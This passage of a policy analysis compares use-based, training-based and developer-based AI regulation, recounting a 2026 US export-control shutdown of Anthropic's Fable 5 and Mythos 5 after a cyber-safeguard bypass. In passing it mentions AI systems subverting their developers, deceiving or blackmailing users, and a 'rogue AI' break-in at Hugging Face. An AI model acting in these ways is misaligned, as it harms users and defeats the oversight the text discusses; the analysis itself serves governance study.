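| Harm during tests | Isolated test environments, live monitoring, incident reports | Changing training methods that encourage harmful behaviour |
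| Dangerous discoveries | Secrecy, reports to the government, limits on risky research | Preventing models from gaining the ability |
| Theft | Security checks on models in use | Preventing the creation of weights that nobody can protect |

Accidents in testing are the easiest danger for the mandate to cover, because containment works even if the model misbehaves. The mandate can also mostly cover internal deployment, provided that assessors see the real systems and somebody can act on what they find. It could limit who learns of dangerous discoveries and get help to defenders sooner, but it couldn't guarantee that nobody made such a discovery by accident.

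Gating deployment addresses theft least well, because a thief can take weights while they are in storage or before training has finished. Lawmakers could fill most of this gap by also requiring security for stored weights, without deciding who may train a model. But if a state can defeat the best available security, the only sure protection is not to create the weights.

Use and training are hard to separate inside a company. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, sometimes with software tools, so it is acting while its developer trains it. Anthropic also uses Model 2 to generate data. A regulator who can ban dangerous uses can also block part of a training run if either activity counts as a use. If neither does, the rules may not cover incidents that begin before the model is finished.

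Assessors could examine training without the power to stop it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make with confidence, including that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers. To check this claim, assessors would need access to training records and reward rules, but not authority to license the run. If they found the claim was false, a use-based regulator could forbid the company to run the finished model. It could not order the company to stop training its next model, which is what some of the employees in Mills's report want.

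## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market with a letter about exports, although Congress has never given a US agency explicit power to withdraw a finished AI model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. The department restricted only who could use the two models and claimed no say in how Anthropic trained them, so the case shows how authority over access can work in practice.

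### The executive order of 2 June

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns protecting government systems, hospitals, banks and utilities from cyberattacks. Under Section 3, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to select those partners.

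The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy forum, says Trump would have needed a statute, existing or new, to create such a requirement lawfully. But section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department already had the power to require licences for exports. The disclaimer therefore meant only that the order created no new licensing power.

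### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company wouldn't let it use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said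 it cut off a telecoms company quickly when the government asked. According to the Washington Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official said the government spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

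The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Under the order, Anthropic had to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The order covered people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but it can't distinguish a French student in Boston from an American one. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a check.

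On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

| Dates | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
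| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | Selected US organisations |
| From 1 July | General public | Selected US organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

A future order of this kind might not shut out Americans. The law firm HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality.

### Treating remote access as an export

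Suppose a Canadian lawyer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question. The model runs on a server and sends back an answer, but the lawyer never receives the weights. To require a licence for this under export law, the Commerce Department had to treat the model as a controlled item and the lawyer's access to it as an export.

American export law already treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also require a single company to get a licence, without public rule-making, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China.

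Applying these tools to a chatbot was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives three main reasons:

- **The item.** The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify any such item.
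- **The access.** In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have it.
- **The reach.** One of the two provisions cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The department used it to cover every foreign national in the world.

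Mayer Brown does allow that the risk from foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities.

The department's best reply on access is probably that, if a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers (distillation), access hands over part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because export rules already deal with a similar case. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes, with much work, recover the source code from it. The analogy is reasonable, though distillation campaigns on the scale Anthropic has described may recover useful abilities with less effort than reverse engineering does.

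Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the department. He found its legal theory plausible because some answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information necessary for a cyberattack tool. It would then not matter whether using a model counts as releasing it, since the user receives the answer itself. But Rozenshtein wrote a day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. It would also be hard to justify blocking a recipe or a contract summary on this theory, unless the filters were too weak to separate them from dangerous answers.

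No court has settled the question through this case. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic, which was losing sales every day, negotiated instead of suing. This was probably faster, but it left the government free to make the same legal claim again.

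### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. A foreigner who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore have got the same help from a Chinese model.

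Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings, and that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

The administration described the bypass as much more serious. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only when he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident, and that a fix or a pause would have avoided the whole affair. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected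 a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

Publicly, an Amazon spokesperson has said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had also stressed his concern about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. That is different from saying Fable 5 was unusually unsafe. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason not to exaggerate.

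The public evidence favours Anthropic on the harm that Amazon demonstrated. Anthropic compared the bypass with existing tools, which is also the first criterion in the severity scale it later proposed. But its tests can't show what else the technique might have unlocked. On 12 June, officials knew that one request had got past the filters on a model with exceptional hacking skills, and they couldn't be sure how many others would. This was a fair reason to ask for a short pause while somebody checked, but a much weaker reason to keep the model offline for over two weeks.

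The bypass also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, because Anthropic's partners already had that model with the cyber safeguards lifted. The earlier argument about foreign organisations on the Mythos access list is a more likely explanation.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique with the new classifier described earlier. The classifier produced more false positives for defenders, although Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

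Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led it to act.

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. The government eventually accepted much less. Besides the classifier, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for government tests. The US has no licensing system for AI models, but Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s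 Mythos, Fable*.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, each approved by the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch, but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer.

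OpenAI complied because it saw the process as the quickest route to a wider release, but said publicly that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out complete attacks.

The wider release came on 9 July, after a 13-day delay, when OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC there had been a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and Bessent. The government did not send an export letter this time. OpenAI might have cooperated without one, since its talks with officials began before the Fable 5 shutdown, but it also knew what had happened to a competitor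 two weeks earlier.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished it in early August and went through it with selected companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies there agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the government didn't publish it. The test for a covered model is classified under the order, but the framework isn't. A White House official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that the government didn't have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified.

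Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it, so the framework would also restrict internal deployment. But officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release, so a developer could still use an early version internally for a long time before any review.

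Open-weight models are exempt, and the framework reportedly says that nothing in it should restrict them once they are released. This creates the incentive described earlier, because a developer can avoid review by publishing a model's weights.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises two features of the executive order. The NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although that status brings early access to the strongest models. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. Both proposals seem compatible with keeping the test secret.

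The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The charge of de facto licensing

Conner also made the fullest version of the charge in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. It argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. In its account, the government sets a secret standard, influences who gets early access and clears the public launch, and companies that might refuse have seen what export controls did to Anthropic. An anonymous AI executive made a similar complaint to Politico,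 calling the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime", according to The Next Web (2026).

The Center worries most about abuse. With no public rules, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company's launch while letting a competitor he has invested in go ahead. The Center presents both cases as hypothetical. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

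The administration defends its actions by saying that the framework is voluntary, that the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, and that the export controls were a last resort against one company that wouldn't fix a serious flaw. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An official told Axios that other models then on the market raised no comparable concern because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

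The same official also said that any model at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration first, which undercuts the claim that review is voluntary. A developer may be free to decline the 30-day review, but it can't know whether an export letter will follow. On the evidence so far, "de facto licensing" fairly describes the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 launches. The rules are secret, so it is harder to judge how much pressure later launches have involved.

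Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made the same case in an essay published shortly before the letter arrived, and had also asked for protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress similarly says Congress may need to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

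A process like this could have changed the outcome in June. The main factual question was whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, and CAISI could probably have tested that within days. If officials had been required to give written reasons that a judge could review, the government would have had to show why a result that Haiku 4.5 could also produce justified withdrawing Fable 5. It might have had a good answer, but the company would have known what it was accused of, and its competitors would have learned which standard applied to them.

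Throughout the dispute, Anthropic remained legally free to train new models, although for two weeks some of its foreign researchers couldn't use its two strongest models. The Commerce Department claimed authority only over foreigners' access to the models. This still stopped all sales of Fable 5, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users it was allowed to serve. Even with a perfect nationality check, it would have lost every foreign customer until officials were satisfied with the safeguards.

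## How wide a mandate over dangerous uses has to be

The June order showed that a mandate over access can have wide effects even when its legal scope is narrow. People who want governments to regulate uses instead of training usually hope that both the scope and the effects will be narrow, so that most developers and users never notice the mandate.

### The case for regulating use

Perault (2025) set out the position for the venture capital firm a16z in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. His main concern is competition. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply with a law about training, but a start-up can't, so customers would have fewer companies to choose from. a16z invests in start-ups and would gain from lighter rules, but fixed costs do weigh more on small firms.

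Perault also notes that Congress didn't regulate the design of TCP/IP, the protocol that connects computers on the internet, or the protocols behind websites and email. People could build what they liked with these protocols but were liable if they broke the law. Likewise, someone who attacks a person with a hammer is liable for the attack, but lawmakers don't dictate how to make hammers. Perault thinks existing laws on fraud, civil rights and competition already cover most harmful uses of AI. He would rather governments enforced those laws better, for instance by training prosecutors to build cases involving AI.

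The comparison works well for fraud, which a court can punish and partly put right. It works much less well for a biological weapon, because punishment can't undo an epidemic and because governments do control how people make some dangerous goods, such as explosives. Perault's argument supports leaving training unregulated, but because it relies on punishment after the fact, it doesn't show that gating should replace training rules.

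The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a related argument about liability in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). The maker of a general-purpose tool can't ensure that nobody misuses it, any more than the maker of a web browser can. If the law held makers responsible anyway, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to build such tools. Howard would instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

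In February 2026 an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum argued for regulating use on grounds of enforceability and free speech. On enforceability, a regulator can easily find and fine a company that sells a service to the public, whereas model weights are a file, and once copies are circulating, a licence for the original training run no longer controls them. Before the weights circulate, the advantage of regulating use is less clear, because a very large training run needs a data centre, which is much easier to find than one malicious user among millions.

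The free-speech argument is that publishing a model may be a form of expression, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley that this protection covers computer source code. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that language models are "pure speech", so a restriction on them would have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees and places AI outputs in categories that get weaker protection, such as tools that help people speak or listen.

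If the Lawfare essay is right, its argument is also a problem for gating. American courts are most suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. A rule about which questions a chatbot may answer is about content, whereas a licence for large training runs applies regardless of what the model later outputs. A government could probably defend a ban on detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. It would find it harder to defend a legal duty to block most biology questions, as Anthropic chose to do when it launched Fable 5, because so many of the blocked questions were harmless. A company can voluntarily block that broadly without raising this problem.

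### Where a computing threshold now falls

Recent figures have further weakened the case for using computing power to decide which models to regulate. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. President Biden's executive order had used 10^26 operations as its reporting threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the count includes post-training and quotes Kaplan as saying that many of the models used considerably less. A commenter there points out that the largest models, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, may have used more than 10^26.

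A lower threshold would cover more of these models, but also more small companies. A draft AI safety bill by Anthropic, leaked in October, set the threshold at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

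Kaplan's figures weaken that comparison. If most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, their totals were less than ten times the line Sacks considers far too low, and some may have been close to it. Lawmakers who raised the line to spare start-ups would therefore also exempt models from one of the leading developers.

The problem gets worse as training becomes more efficient. As an illustration, suppose that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of $k$ each year. A company can then train a model that once took 10^26 operations with only 10^25 after

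$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln k}$$

years, which is about 2.1 years if $k = 3$. Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring more and more companies up to any fixed line. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that lawmakers who use such thresholds must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the line. Raising it keeps the number manageable, but lets more of the efficient models through.

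OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls this loss an excellent research tool but notes that it isn't affected by the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore make a model much better at finding software vulnerabilities without changing its pre-training loss.

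### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that lawmakers should regulate neither models nor uses in the first instance, but the large companies that develop frontier AI. (Dean Ball later worked in the White House science office and then joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover.)

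Computing thresholds can miss capable models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. Lawmakers also have to decide what computing power to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy. If two states differ on whether to count that computing power, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

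A regulator could instead look for dangerous abilities directly and apply the law only to models that have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities or disclose them. A use-based mandate has the same problem. If a developer has to build expensive gates whenever its tests find a dangerous ability, it has a reason to run fewer tests unless the law requires them.

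They object mainly that regulating use comes too late for some of the worst risks. A model may develop a tendency to deceive people during training, and users cannot see or correct it. A rule about how a person may use a model does not address the risk that the model will blackmail that person. They also doubt that legislators can list the important uses of a general-purpose technology in advance.

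Rules on use can also be burdensome. The International Center for Law & Economics found that most American state bills on AI don't regulate how developers build systems, but many are still broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill on discrimination that lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI system that materially affected access to jobs, loans and similar opportunities. A firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* makes a similar complaint about Colorado's SB 205 and the bills modelled on it.

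These examples are a weaker argument against a mandate over weapons and cyberattacks. The Texas bill was broad because hiring and lending are everyday activities, whereas few people ever need to write an exploit or grow a dangerous virus. The examples do show that a mandate's breadth depends on which uses it lists.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying the law to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. Regulators already oversee banks at the company level, because a bank's products change constantly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They approve drugs product by product, because a drug hardly changes after it leaves the factory. Frontier AI seems closer to banking, since a developer can alter a model, its tools or its filters at any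 time. The regulator could ask for regular reports and wouldn't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

The spending threshold determines only which companies the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe obligations for those companies that range from public disclosure to supervision as strict as that of nuclear plants. A developer-based law could therefore include a use-based mandate, jurisdiction over training, or both.

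| | Use-based mandate | Training jurisdiction | Developer-based regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must inspect | Finished models, classifiers and customer checks | Chips, computing power and training runs | Spending, then procedures, security and models |
| When the rule acts | When someone offers or uses a listed ability | Before or during training | Continuously, once a company is large enough |
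| Who is covered | Developers, hosting companies and users | Anyone training above the threshold | A few large companies |
| What escapes | Private copies, and harm before deployment | Capable models below the threshold, and misuse of existing models | Small or foreign developers, and hosts that do little research |
| Cost of being too strict | Honest users lose help, or get a weaker model | Nobody gets the benefits of a model that would have been safe | Large companies waste effort, and may move research elsewhere |
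| Cost of being too lax | An attacker gets help | A dangerous model exists, and others may steal or copy it | A dangerous company stays unsupervised |

Errors under a use-based mandate are often easier to correct. A developer can restore a wrongly blocked virologist's access within days, but a company that abandons a training run may not get its chips and staff back. A mistake that helps an attacker build a weapon, though, may be impossible to correct under any of the three mandates.

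Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their proposal. The first is that a company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one. The second is that if models well behind the frontier become dangerous, a law for the largest developers will not cover many of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. It already seems to be happening to some extent, since the open models described earlier trail closed ones in cybersecurity by months. The law would not cover a cloud company that serves one of these models to thousands of people but does no frontier research.

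### How a narrow mandate could widen

Suppose that a legislature passes a mandate limited to help with biological and chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks, with no authority over training. Critics can argue that it will end up covering all frontier AI anyway:

1. Dangerous abilities come inside general-purpose models.
2. The regulator therefore has to test every frontier model to learn which ones need gates.
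3. On those models, classifiers have to read all the traffic to find the few bad requests.
4. Anyone can avoid the gates on a model with open weights, so the regulator must also decide which models developers may publish.

The claim about general-purpose models is largely true, as the earlier examples from software repair and gene therapy showed. But some dangerous abilities may exist outside frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with two models, a skilled agent that has no sensitive knowledge about pathogens and a weaker model that does. The two could be alarming together even if neither is alarming alone. A regulator who looked only at the most capable models would miss this combination, so the mandate might have to cover some smaller models.

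Testing every frontier model also seems unavoidable, but the workload is manageable. If ten companies each released six models a year, the regulator would have 60 to test, and a short test could clear those that were plainly weaker than one it had already examined. Developers would not need a licence to train, because the regulator can test models after training is finished.

A commentary in Fortune (2026), however, argues that testers can't anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools invented after the test. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use. A regulator who accepted this would need a mandate to supervise models for as long as they were on sale, which is much wider than a mandate to test them once before release.

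Classifiers on a gated model have to screen everything, since they can't tell that a request is harmless without processing it. But developers already do this, and the government doesn't need to see the text. It could require a company to run a classifier, check the classifier's error rates on test requests, and seek a court order before reading anyone's conversations. Universal screening raises serious privacy concerns, particularly where companies also store the traffic, but it doesn't by itself give the state control of a model.

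Open weights are the best reason to expect the mandate to widen. For the reasons given earlier, a serious mandate needs some power over release, at least for models with a listed ability, but it doesn't need power over training.

Because foreign developers would continue to publish weights, the regulator might then ask for power over who may download or possess them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that if dangerous models become widespread, governments may consider strict rules on use and possession, which would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. A mandate with such rules would no longer be narrow. Lawmakers can decline to go that far, but then they have to spend more on defence and accept that some attackers will use ungated models.

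On this evidence, a mandate over a few dangerous uses probably widens until it affects every frontier model. The regulator doesn't have to control all of those models, though, because widening the mandate mostly adds to what it has to know.

### Inspecting and forbidding

A power to inspect lets officials test a model, read records or visit a company. A power to forbid lets them stop a sale, a release or a use. A mandate can be wide in the first and narrow in the second:

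| Area | What the regulator may need to inspect | What it may need to forbid |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | Each finished model, with its safeguards on and off | Nothing, unless a test finds a listed ability |
| Hosted services | Classifiers, customer checks and their error rates | Offering a listed ability without a gate |
| Open weights | Models that developers plan to publish | Publishing a model with a listed ability, perhaps for a limited time |
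| Internal deployment | Company records and monitoring of agents | Particular uses inside the company |

American states have so far mostly passed laws that provide for inspection. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the power to check. The information should also help lawmakers decide later whether they need stricter rules.

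That last purpose means an inspection law can lead to a wider one. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment. Incidents also add pressure to widen a law. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and the state senator Scott Wiener called the narrower law a mistake. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked the state to toughen the law, which it had originally opposed. This kind of widening is open and democratic, since the legislature has to vote for it, and it is less worrying than a regulator stretching an old power in private would be.

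Inspection can also turn into prohibition through delay. If a company may not release a model until the regulator has finished testing it, the regulator can block the model by never finishing. A law could prevent this by setting a deadline, after which the company may release the model unless the regulator has stated in writing that it found a listed ability. The deadline would have to allow enough time for testing, because a regulator with too few testers might otherwise object to every model as a precaution.

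Anthropic's leaked bill shows how differently people can judge the power to inspect companies and the power to block models. Sacks complained that the bill would cover too many companies. But according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), it would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were angry because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The bill could subject too many companies to inspection and still give the government too little power to block a dangerous model.

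Anthropic said it would revise its draft bill. According to Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthropic turned existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things it wants (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz replies that people treat such a draft as what a company is asking for, and that this one was a poor starting point.

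### Keeping the mandate narrow

A legislature that wants to keep the mandate from widening could write a closed list of restricted abilities into the law, so that the regulator can't add to it alone. The harm thresholds in Anthropic's draft are close to such a list, but they describe outcomes, and officials would still have to guess whether a model could cause them. Abilities are easier to test for. An entry might be "finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software with little human help".

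The wording of the list matters more than its length. A single entry worded only as "cybersecurity" would cover a large part of the software industry. Lawmakers could limit each entry to help that goes well beyond what people can get elsewhere, as the Frontier Act does for weapons. A closed list will also miss new dangers, so the regulator might need an emergency power to add an entry for, say, 90 days while the legislature considers it.

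Judicial review would let a developer or a customer challenge an order in court. A judge can check whether the ability is on the list, whether the government tested for it, and whether a smaller restriction would have been enough, but can't estimate the chance of an epidemic. Courts would have to rule quickly, because losing customers for months would hurt a company badly even if it won the case. Some evidence would be too dangerous to publish, so both the judge and the company's lawyers would need clearance to see it. The review would offer much less protection if only the government could present secret evidence.

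Expiry dates suit this field unusually well because a gate mostly inconveniences honest users once an open model offers the same help. A restriction could lapse after a year unless the regulator showed that it still made a difference, with longer periods for biology, where defences take longer to build. Renewal could become routine, however. Congress put an expiry date on Section 702, the 2008 law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and has extended it repeatedly, including in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Requiring fresh evidence for each renewal might help, since requiring only a vote has not ended that programme.

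Defenders of gating can also point out that most sessions never trigger a safeguard. On Fable 5 at launch, fewer than 5% did. That is a fair answer to the claim that gating disrupts everyone's work, but the figure for a single session is flattering. If each session had an independent 5% chance of triggering a classifier, someone with 100 sessions would have a chance of

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

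of meeting one at least once. At a rate of 0.05%, the chance would be about 5%. In reality the triggers aren't independent, and fall mostly on biologists and security researchers, so a typical user does better than this and a virologist much worse. And a session that triggers nothing has still gone through the filter, which matters if somebody changes what the filter looks for.

### The same filter with a different list

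Anthropic's method of training classifiers does not require the written list of blocked content to be about weapons. A developer, or a government with power over one, could add criticism of a president to the list and retrain the classifier.

Political screening is also technically easier than weapons screening. In the earlier example, only about 0.2% of flags were correct because attackers were so rare. Suppose instead that the target is a political subject that comes up in one session in 100. If the classifier again catches 95% of its targets and wrongly flags 0.05% of other sessions, the share of correct flags is

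$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.0005 \times 0.99} \approx 0.95$$

or about 95%. The censor doesn't need to know the user's intentions either, because the subject itself is forbidden. Identity checks then supply the name of the person who asked.

China already has a system of this kind. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image, as well as content that promotes terrorism or violence. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A provider that finds a user doing something illegal with its service must act against the user, for instance by suspending the account, keep records, and report the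 matter. Separate rules on AI-generated media, from January 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity document.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical standards for the screening in a 2024 technical document. Providers should keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and a set of at least 500 test questions that the model ought to refuse, of which it should refuse at least 95%. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The two percentages are a catch rate and a limit on false positives, the same quantities that Anthropic's researchers balance when they set a threshold for chemical weapons.

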